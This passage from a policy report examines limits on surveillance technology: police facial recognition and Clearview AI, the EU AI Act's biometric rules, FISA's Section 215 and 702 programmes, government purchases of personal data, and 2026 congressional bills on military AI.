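Smith acknowledged that the pledges would be less effective unless other companies joined, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. The main police suppliers did not join. Kashmir Hill, who reported the Williams case for The New York Times that month, called the three announcements "largely symbolic" because police mostly bought from lesser-known firms such as NEC, Cognitec, Rank One Computing and Clearview AI.

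Clearview, a New York start-up, built its database by copying photographs from social media and other websites without asking permission. An officer uploads a face and gets back other pictures of the person, with links to the pages they came from. The database can include anyone who has appeared in a photograph online, whereas a mugshot database mainly covers people the police have arrested. In January 2020 Hill reported that the database held more than three billion images and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had used Clearview in the previous year. In March 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that the company had 30 billion images and had run nearly a million searches for American police.

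Clearview's federal business has grown too. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. Amazon had exempted finding missing people from its own moratorium. Clearview has also built a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates, according to *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026). An officer could then photograph someone at a demonstration and get something close to a dossier on them.

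Laws have restricted Clearview, which was not bound by its competitors' pledges. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting people's biometric data. The ACLU sued Clearview under that law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. It also agreed not to give Illinois government agencies, including the police, access to the database until 2027.

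European regulators have had less success with Clearview, which has no office in their countries. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined the company more than €90 million and have struggled to collect the money. In October 2026 Clearview was still fighting a British fine, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

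### City and state laws

A small legislature can evidently act almost as fast as a company. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own police from using facial recognition, less than four months after a supervisor introduced the measure. Boston passed a ban on 24 June 2020, two weeks after Amazon's announcement. Portland, Oregon, went further that September by also barring private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

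States took longer and mostly chose conditions over bans. Washington passed a law in March 2020 that requires a warrant or an emergency for most continuous or real-time surveillance. Its sponsor in the state senate worked for Microsoft, and Smith praised the law. The ACLU opposed it because the group wanted a moratorium. Maine passed a much stricter law in 2021 that bans most government use, with exceptions such as the investigation of serious crimes. Since 2024, Maryland has barred police from arresting someone based on a match alone. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology counted fifteen states that had limited police use in some way by the end of 2024.

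Some of these laws did not last. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval before using facial recognition, then replaced the requirement with looser conditions a year later. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 and lifted much of it in 2022 as violent crime rose. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in 2023. Because lawmakers voted on these measures publicly, voters could at least hold them responsible.

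A local ban also applies only within its own area. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked officers elsewhere to run searches for them. A department neighbouring Austin used Clearview for this. A statewide rule makes such requests harder, but only a federal law could bind the FBI or the immigration agencies.

### No federal law, and more federal use

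The United States still had no federal statute on police facial recognition in early December 2026. The police reform bill before Congress in June 2020 would have restricted federal use and banned the software on body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. The House passed the bill twice, but the Senate never did.

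Later that June, six Democrats proposed a separate moratorium on government use. Ayanna Pressley's office presented the bill as a successor to the companies' pledges in *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (2020). Supporters have repeatedly reintroduced it, most recently in September 2026 (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026) reports that the latest version would require explicit authorisation from Congress for any federal biometric system. States would lose some federal grants unless they passed matching bans.

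Federal agencies have meanwhile expanded their use of facial recognition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches on outside services before requiring any training. Immigration officers now use an app called Mobile Fortify on American streets. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app shows biographical details and whether the person is under a deportation order. The privacy group EPIC (2026) wrote that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives people no right to refuse a scan and keeps the data for 15 years. According to Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, the app has made mistakes and officers have used it on American citizens.

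Three senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using its mobile facial recognition app (Office of Edward J. Markey, *Markey, Wyden, and Merkley Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App*, 2025), but the agency kept using it. In June 2026 Cox obtained an internal document showing that ICE planned to offer a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. This app would check a person's immigration status against hundreds of millions of images. A bill introduced in February 2026, which Congress has not passed, would ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using such systems, require them to delete the data, and let individuals and state attorneys general seek penalties (Office of Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

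In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, issued a directive that barred its officers from taking enforcement action on a face match alone and let citizens opt out of some scans. The department needed no approval from outside the executive to remove those limits, and according to WIRED it did so quietly before it approved Mobile Fortify.

### What the European rule allows

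Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Magenta (2026), in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, summarises them:

- a search for missing people or for victims of abduction or trafficking
- the prevention of an imminent threat, such as a terrorist attack
- a search for suspects in a limited list of serious crimes

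The crimes on the list include murder, rape and armed robbery, and the suspected offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Police can use the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law permitting live recognition, and that law can be stricter than the Act. The police force must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Before each use, the force needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which limits the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency, officers can start without authorisation but must apply within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. No one may make a decision that harms a person legally based on the match alone.

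Police must also report each use to two regulators, one for AI and one for data protection, and the Commission publishes yearly totals. An Italian or German force that skips these steps breaks the law, and a defence lawyer or regulator can use the missing paperwork against it. Washington County's officers, by contrast, could ignore Amazon's advice about thresholds without telling anyone.

Retrospective searches come under a separate, looser part of the Act. Police need authorisation within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. Critics regard the distinction between live and retrospective searches as a large gap, because a search of yesterday's footage can reveal as much about who attended a march as a live scan. The Act also bans building a face database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which closely matches Clearview's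 method.

### The exclusion of national security

Article 2 exempts AI systems that a state or a company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore scan a railway station for a suspected spy without following the steps in Article 5. If the city police used the same cameras to look for a robber, the Act would apply.

The Commission's original proposal exempted only military systems. The member states' governments added defence and national security in December 2022, when they agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban on live recognition with no exceptions for police, and its text omitted the wider exemption. The two sides settled in December 2023 after three days of talks. They agreed to Parliament's prohibition in principle, with the police exceptions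 and national security exemption that the governments wanted.

Governments based their case on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state alone. The Act's preamble adds that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. France pressed hardest, according to minutes of closed meetings that the journalists' group Investigate Europe published in January 2025. The treaty argument is strong for an army or an intelligence agency but weaker for the companies that supply them, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security when it makes private firms retain or hand over data.

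The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and other civil liberties groups warned that governments would stretch the label to cover protesters or migrants. The word "exclusively" gives courts some grounds to resist this, but nobody can challenge a system they don't know about. The exemption also means the Act would not have helped in Anthropic's dispute. If a European defence ministry had wanted the two uses that Anthropic refused, both would probably have fallen outside the Act.

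### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

Hungary tested the ban within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament allowed Pride marches to be prohibited and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Lawyers at civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5 because attending a march is not on the list of serious crimes. The Commission said it was examining the law, but it had not taken Hungary to court over the AI Act by the time a very large crowd marched in Budapest that June.

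The European Commission acted faster over Italy, where the government had drafted a decree on police use of facial recognition. At the end of July 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was "a clear prohibition". A parliamentary committee then postponed its vote on the draft, and the government promised to respect European law, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). The spokesperson overstated the prohibition, which has exceptions. Italian ministers thought security and innovation could coexist, and il Giornale's *Controlli IA, braccio di ferro Roma-Bruxelles* (2026) presented England as a model, citing 1,400 arrests there. That figure doesn't show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.

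In response to the Commission's warning, Italy's cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August. It kept the basic scheme but added review by both a prosecutor and a judge and ruled out a permanent biometric archive, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) explains that police may store images from squares, stadiums and marches for seven days but may run recognition on them only after a crime. Even then, they may only confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. Italy had begun using real-time recognition by 1 October, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026).

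The Act's penalties remain largely untested against police. Companies that break its prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The Commission announced that enforcement of the prohibitions would begin on 2 August 2026, with EU and national authorities sharing responsibility, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

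Amendments in 2026 left the ban on live recognition in force but postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act classes retrospective facial recognition as high-risk, so its authorisation requirement was postponed too. Until then, police searches of stored footage depend on national law and on a 2016 EU directive that allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

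### Speed, coverage and durability

The companies took four days to act, and the EU took about three years and nine months to go from proposal to ban. Those figures somewhat exaggerate the difference. The ACLU (2020) pointed out that Amazon had taken two years to act after the ACLU revealed the company's sales to police. The EU could also have started earlier, since a leaked Commission draft from January 2020 considered a temporary ban of up to five years, but the Commission dropped the idea. Measured from the first serious demand, the wait was roughly two years for Amazon's pause and five for the European ban. In the meantime, Europe's police had to obey data protection law, whereas police in most American states could buy from Clearview.

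A company's pledge restricts only that company, so the police can buy from another, much as the Pentagon did when Google left Project Maven. Article 5 restricts the police themselves, whether they buy the software or build it. Its rules on live recognition bind police in 25 of the 27 member states, because Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs from EU rules on police cooperation. But it covers only live recognition in public places, while IBM's withdrawal, though narrow in other ways, did not distinguish between live and retrospective searches. Neither approach restricts an intelligence agency that has a willing supplier.

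Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to have withdrawn their pledges, though either could do so at any time without a vote. The pledges are now almost as old as Google's weapons pledge was when Google dropped it. They may have lasted because neither company gave up much revenue. Microsoft also tied its promise to a law that Congress never passed, so it would have to break its word openly to start selling to police.

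Article 5 can be repealed only if the Commission proposes it and both the Parliament and a large majority of governments agree. This protects it well against a single minister, but less well against a change in political opinion. The EU took more than three years to pass its high-risk rules, but the delay to them, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, was law by the end of July 2026, about eight months later.

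## American surveillance law, from phone records to purchased data

Unlike the EU's AI Act, which exempts national security work, American law regulates intelligence agencies, mainly through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cites FISA as a limit, so the act's history is a fair test of a promise to stay within "lawful use". For seven years the NSA secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls under FISA, with a court's approval. After a leak made the programme public, an appeals court ruled that the law had not authorised it.

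Congress passed FISA after a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, examined how the NSA, the FBI and the CIA had spied on Americans. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, which decides whether the government may put a suspected foreign agent under surveillance. The court sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

### How "relevant" came to cover every phone call

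After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the NSA to collect phone records in bulk without seeking court approval. In 2006 his administration moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which had amended FISA. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible things", including company records, if it showed the FISA court reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation". An earlier version of the provision had required specific facts linking the person in the records to a foreign power, according to *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), in which the Second Circuit ruled against the programme.

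The government argued that Section 215 allowed it to collect everybody's phone records, although most readers of the statute would have assumed that the FBI could get only a suspect's. Nobody could tell in advance which calls were terrorists', it said, but analysts could find them by tracing who had called whom. That worked only if the NSA already held everybody's records, including old ones, so the government considered all of them relevant. The FISA court accepted this argument in May 2006 and renewed its order about every ninety days. None of its judges wrote an opinion explaining this reading of Section 215 until August 2013, after the programme had become public.

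The phone companies sent the NSA new records every day, listing both numbers on each call, its time and its length, but not what anyone said. An analyst could start a search only from a number that the NSA had reason to link to a terrorist group, and in 2012 the agency used fewer than 300 such numbers. But the analyst could then look up that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had 75 contacts, one search would reach 75 × 75 × 75 phones, or more than 420,000.

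Phone records can reveal a good deal even if they don't include what was said on the calls. The Second Circuit gave the example of a call to a hotline, which may show that the caller is a rape victim or is considering suicide.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, examined the legal argument for the programme in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Three of its five members concluded that the statute did not authorise the programme. The board thought the government's position amounted to claiming that "essentially all telephone records are relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations", as quoted in Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program*. It also pointed out that Section 215 referred to "an" investigation,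 so Congress apparently had a particular case in mind rather than a permanent store of data for future cases.

### Clapper's answer and Snowden's leak

At a public Senate hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew from secret briefings that this was untrue, but he could not say so publicly without revealing classified information. Clapper did not publicly correct his answer before the leak.

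On 5 June The Guardian published a FISA court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Clapper, who was never prosecuted for his answer to the committee, first told an interviewer that it was the "least untruthful" one he could give. He later apologised to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer, saying he had not been thinking of Section 215. The first account suggests that he meant to protect a secret, and the second that he made a mistake.

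### Why oversight did not stop the programme

The programme had more overseers than most government activities, and some of them did their jobs well. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the FISA court that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, of which only about a tenth met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the agency had broken the privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively". For months he made the NSA ask the court's permission for each search. But the court was enforcing its rules for searching the records while the collection continued, and no opposing lawyer argued that the NSA should not have had the records.

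The intelligence committees in Congress knew about the programme too. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, the Justice Department provided a classified summary that all members could read in a secure room, but the House committee did not tell the rest of the House it was available. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall warned publicly that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government interpreted the Patriot Act. They could not reveal the interpretation, and Congress renewed the law.

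PCLOB could do nothing for much of this time because it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012. Its first full-time chairman took office a week before The Guardian's story. The ordinary courts did not provide a check either. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the monitoring was secret and the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them.

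People with reason to challenge the programme's legality did not know it existed, and those who did know mostly checked whether the NSA was following its rules.

### The 2015 ruling and the USA FREEDOM Act

The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so the leaked order gave it the proof it needed to sue, which it did within a week. A district judge dismissed the case, but on 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

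The judges compared the orders with grand jury subpoenas, because Section 215 allowed the government to obtain only what a subpoena or similar court order could. A subpoena may ask for a great many documents, but no grand jury had ever demanded every existing and future record. The court called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", in a passage that EFF quotes. The government's reasoning would also have allowed it to collect everyone's financial records, medical records and email metadata, according to the part of the ruling that the ACLU quotes. The court also did not accept that Congress had approved the secret interpretation by renewing the statute.

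The court did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and it did not order an immediate halt. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit rules, mostly symbolically* saw little practical significance in the ruling because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks. Congress replaced the provision on 2 June with the USA FREEDOM Act, which passed the House by 338 votes to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32.

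Under the new act, the phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a "specific selection term", such as a particular person or phone number. It could follow contacts for two steps instead of three. The act also required the government to publish or summarise the FISA court's important opinions, and allowed the court to hear from outside lawyers. Bulk collection ended that November.

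Even under the narrower programme, the NSA obtained more than 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering only 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted three years of records because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped the programme in early 2019, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

### Section 702 and the FBI's searches for Americans

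Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allows the government to collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners outside the United States, with the help of American phone and internet companies. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the FISA court to approve the categories of intelligence they want and the rules for gathering it. The agencies can then choose individual targets without a court order for each. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026).

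The agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they do collect Americans' messages to and from the targets. They can then search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The government's lawyers reason that no warrant is needed because the agencies already hold the messages lawfully. Critics call these "backdoor searches", because an agency would need a court order to target the same American's messages directly.

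The FBI has caused most of the controversy, although it receives messages from only about 3 percent of the targets. Agents were supposed to search only when specific facts suggested that they would find foreign intelligence. Violations rose from about 2016, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. In 2018 the FISA court found the FBI's practice inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, but the violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 the department reported improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

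Poor software was part of the cause. The FBI's system searched Section 702 data automatically unless an agent opted out, so some agents broke the rules without knowing it. A tool for running many searches at once could turn one bad decision into thousands of violations. In 2021 the FBI made agents opt in and required a lawyer's approval for large batches. A 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search about an American, and each of these searches to be audited within 180 days. It also banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime.

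| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | About 200,000, or 119,383 by a newer method | Every search, or each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once, with some searches missing |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once, with some searches missing |

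The two figures for 2022 show that the change of method accounts for only a small part of the fall. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be making widespread improper searches, and that most remaining violations were slips such as typing errors. But it had only a year of evidence since the new law and would not predict that the improvement would last. The FBI's audit office was understaffed and about to lose its independence from the bureau's Inspection Division. Some officials worried instead that agents were now so wary of the rules that they might miss a threat.

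The last two rows omit searches that FBI agents made with a filter they used until early 2025. It let an agent pick a name from a list of people who had been in touch with a foreign target and read that person's messages. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains that the FBI did not treat this as a search, so nobody approved, counted or audited it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes the tool more mildly, as a drop-down menu for narrowing a search. In March 2026 the FISA court reportedly found that the FBI was using another such filter and that the NSA and the CIA had similar ones, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The reforms very probably reduced improper searches, but nobody outside the government can say by how much.

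### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has repeatedly come close to requiring a warrant for these searches. In April 2024 an amendment that would have done so failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie, and Congress instead renewed Section 702 for two years. The same dispute held up the next renewal in spring 2026, when lawmakers who wanted a warrant requirement forced a short extension (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Some Democrats' support for giving the agencies this power had evidently depended on their trust in the person in charge.

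The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. Surveillance continued because the law lets existing court approvals run until they expire. The FISA court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, and phone and internet companies must still comply. After that date, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

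In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order that would, if necessary, authorise surveillance to make up for the powers they would lose. If Congress lets a surveillance power expire, the executive may therefore still claim a similar one.

In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Supporters in both parties hoped to do so through the annual defence bill, before the new Congress arrives. Baratta (2026) objects in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan and asked for a warrant requirement and limits on buying data, according to *The restoration of FISA Section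 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress had not restored it by early December.

### Data that agencies can buy

Surveillance under Section 702 at least involves a court, but an agency that buys commercially available information usually needs no judge's approval, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Fourth Amendment covers such purchases.

In 1979 the Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* that people have no constitutional right to keep the numbers they dial from the police, because they share those numbers with the phone company. The government relied on this ruling to defend the phone-records programme. In 2018 the Court limited the ruling in *Carpenter v. United States*. The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone location records for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, without a warrant, and they placed him at nearly 13,000 points. The Court ruled five to four that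 the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of such records from a phone company, because they reveal so much about a person's life. It called its decision narrow and said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security.

In a January 2021 memo to Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. The phone company in that case had acted under a court order, whereas a data broker sells willingly to any customer. The agency kept location data from American phones in a separate database. Its staff needed permission to search it and had received permission five times in two and a half years, but the agency had set this requirement itself and could remove it.

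The agency's legal argument for buying data without a warrant is respectable, since buying something on the open market is not a search in the usual sense. But the reasoning in *Carpenter* depended on how much the records reveal, and they reveal just as much when the government buys them. Until a court decides whether these purchases require a warrant, the agency can follow its own interpretation of the law.

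Statutes leave the same gap. A 1986 law forbids phone and internet companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover brokers who get similar data from phone apps. The NSA has confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic, though not location data from phones it knows to be in the United States. In a report published in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence wrote that the government could never have got permission "to compel billions of people to carry location tracking devices". People now voluntarily carry phones that track their location, and the government can buy that data.

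Wyden and the Republican senator Rand Paul introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021. It would require the government to get a court order before buying data from a broker whenever it would need one to demand the data from a phone or internet company. In July 2023 the House added a similar restriction to the defence bill by voice vote, but negotiators removed it from the final text. On 17 April 2024 the House passed the act itself by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never voted on the bill, and that week rejected Paul's attempt to attach it to the renewal of Section 702.

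The Biden administration had opposed the act because foreign governments and private firms could still have bought data that American agencies could not. That is a disadvantage for an agency looking for foreign spies. But a foreign government cannot arrest, audit or deport an American at home, and the Fourth Amendment restricts the American government in particular because it has those powers.

In 2026 Wyden and others introduced a new Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Congress has not passed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) complained that it largely repackaged a 2023 bill, which had also covered data purchases. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict its own government's data purchases, though a state law does not bind the Pentagon or the NSA.

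### The cost of profiling a million people

An agency that could buy a million people's records used to need a large staff to make sense of them. Suppose it wants a short profile of each person, with their name, home address, the places they visit regularly, and any political, religious or medical connections. Every figure in the table is an illustrative assumption or follows from one.

| | Human analysts | AI model |
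|---|---|---|
| Time for each profile | 4 hours | 2 minutes |
| Total working time | 4 million hours | About 33,000 hours |
| Capacity | 1,800 hours per analyst per year | 1,000 copies running at once |
| Time to finish | One year with about 2,200 analysts | About 33 hours |
| Price | $150,000 per analyst per year | 50,000 tokens (word fragments) per profile, at $1 per million |
| Total cost | About $333 million | $50,000 |

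The conclusion would hold even if the model took ten times as long and cost twenty times as much, because the job would still take only two weeks and cost $1 million. The figures leave out the price of the data, and they exaggerate the contrast somewhat because ordinary software can already match a phone to the address where it is kept overnight. The model replaces the people who would read the remaining, messier data and write down what it suggests about each person.

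Removing the names from the records would not prevent this. The Second Circuit cited a study of credit card records for 1.1 million people, in which researchers could identify 90 percent of them from four known times and places. Inaccurate profiles could also do harm. If 2 percent were wrong, the agency would hold false information about 20,000 people.

AI also makes it less clear how the definitions in existing law apply. FISA defines a "query" of Section 702 data as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve messages. An agency might use a model to process all of a foreign target's messages and summarise what they reveal about every American mentioned in them. Nobody would have typed an American's name, so the agency's lawyers could argue that no query had taken place and that the rules on approval and auditing did not apply. A court might well reject that argument, but the FBI took a similar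 view of its filter.

### The officials' case and the replies to it

Intelligence officials have good reasons for secrecy. A terrorist who learns which companies supply data can switch to others. Officials can also point out that FISA court judges approved the phone-records programme dozens of times and that Congress renewed the statute.

They add that deliberate abuse is rare. The NSA's inspector general told Congress in 2013 that he knew of 12 cases of intentional misuse since 2003, several involving employees who spied on partners or former partners. PCLOB repeatedly accepted that the government had acted in good faith over the phone records, as Techdirt acknowledges. In 2026 the board put the FBI's compliance with the latest search rules at 98.5 percent, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

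Officials also consider Section 702 very valuable. More than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to government figures reported by Michigan Public (2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing Section 702 would "increase risk to the Joint Force".

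The case for Section 702's value is much stronger than the case for the phone-records programme ever was. PCLOB found no threat to the United States in which that programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Officials had defended both programmes as vital, and until the leak nobody outside government could tell which claim was better founded.

The government also took the argument for secrecy too far. An agency has to hide whom it is watching and how. But the government could have disclosed, without naming a suspect, that it read "relevant" to include everyone's phone records. Some terrorists might have used their phones less, but voters could have judged the interpretation before Congress renewed the law. PCLOB wrote that treating those renewals as approval would "undermine the public's ability to know what the law is" (reprinted in Techdirt, 2014).

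The low number of deliberate abuses is reassuring about the agencies' employees, but in the biggest intrusion, employees collected phone records under a court order. A contract that forbids illegal surveillance would not have stopped them, because their own lawyers and the FISA court told them the collection was legal. The public also cannot easily check the number of violations. The Cato Institute (2026) has been suing since October 2024 for records of the FBI's Section 702 violations covering about 14 months.

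A law against mass surveillance can therefore fail if its main terms are loose or if officials can interpret them in secret. The word "relevant" was loose enough to allow the collection of everyone's records. "Specific selection term" was narrow enough to end bulk collection, but the government still collected large numbers of records. A law that accounts for AI would have to cover data that agencies buy or demand, records that analysts look up, and inferences that models make.

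The rule on publishing court opinions has helped, but slowly. The FISA court's March 2025 opinion, which revealed the FBI's first filter, became public six months later. The American Prospect (2026) noted that the public learned of the March 2026 ruling only because The New York Times reported it. In April the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the ruling within 15 days. It was still secret in early December, while Congress was deciding whether to restore the law that the ruling interprets.

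## Congress and the limits on military AI

American intelligence agencies work under a surveillance statute, though it has gaps. The main American rule for weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself. In 2026 members of Congress introduced several bills to put limits on military AI into law, and a Senate committee wrote three prohibitions into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027. Congressional leaders published a negotiated text of the act on 8 December, but neither chamber had voted on it by that evening.

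### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive tells the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. For example, an officer could study a stretch of sea, conclude that the only ships in it are enemy warships, and release a drone that finds and sinks one without further orders. The directive allows this kind of fully autonomous weapon if the department has approved the system.

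New autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before anyone uses the weapons in operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so formal development cannot begin without his approval.

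In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The department can also rewrite the directive at any time. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite in a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. Even if OpenAI's contract locks in the 2023 version, as the company maintains, a looser directive would apply to weapons that use other developers' models.

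Congress has mostly required the department to keep it informed. The 2024 NDAA requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the department must also notify the committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the department can add a classified annex. Lawfare notes that the section also gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis.

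These duties make it harder to hide an exception, but they don't let Congress stop one. A committee may learn of a waiver a month after it took effect.

### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced her AI Guardrails Act in March, soon after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping its two restrictions. Other Democrats followed with their own bills as the Senate Armed Services Committee prepared its draft of the NDAA in June. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate bills and finds broad agreement on barring the Pentagon from using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, or to apply lethal force without meaningful human judgement. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting.

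The bills differ more in how they treat lethal force, what exceptions they allow and how anyone would check that the department complied.

| Bill | Rule on lethal force | Waiver or exception | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No lethal force by an autonomous weapon without appropriate human judgement and supervision | The secretary may waive this rule in "extraordinary circumstances" | For a waiver, proof that the system errs no more often than a trained human |
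| HALO Act (Schiff) | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements, and operators can shut the system off | None reported | Tests with realistic numbers of civilians present, and a store of incident records |
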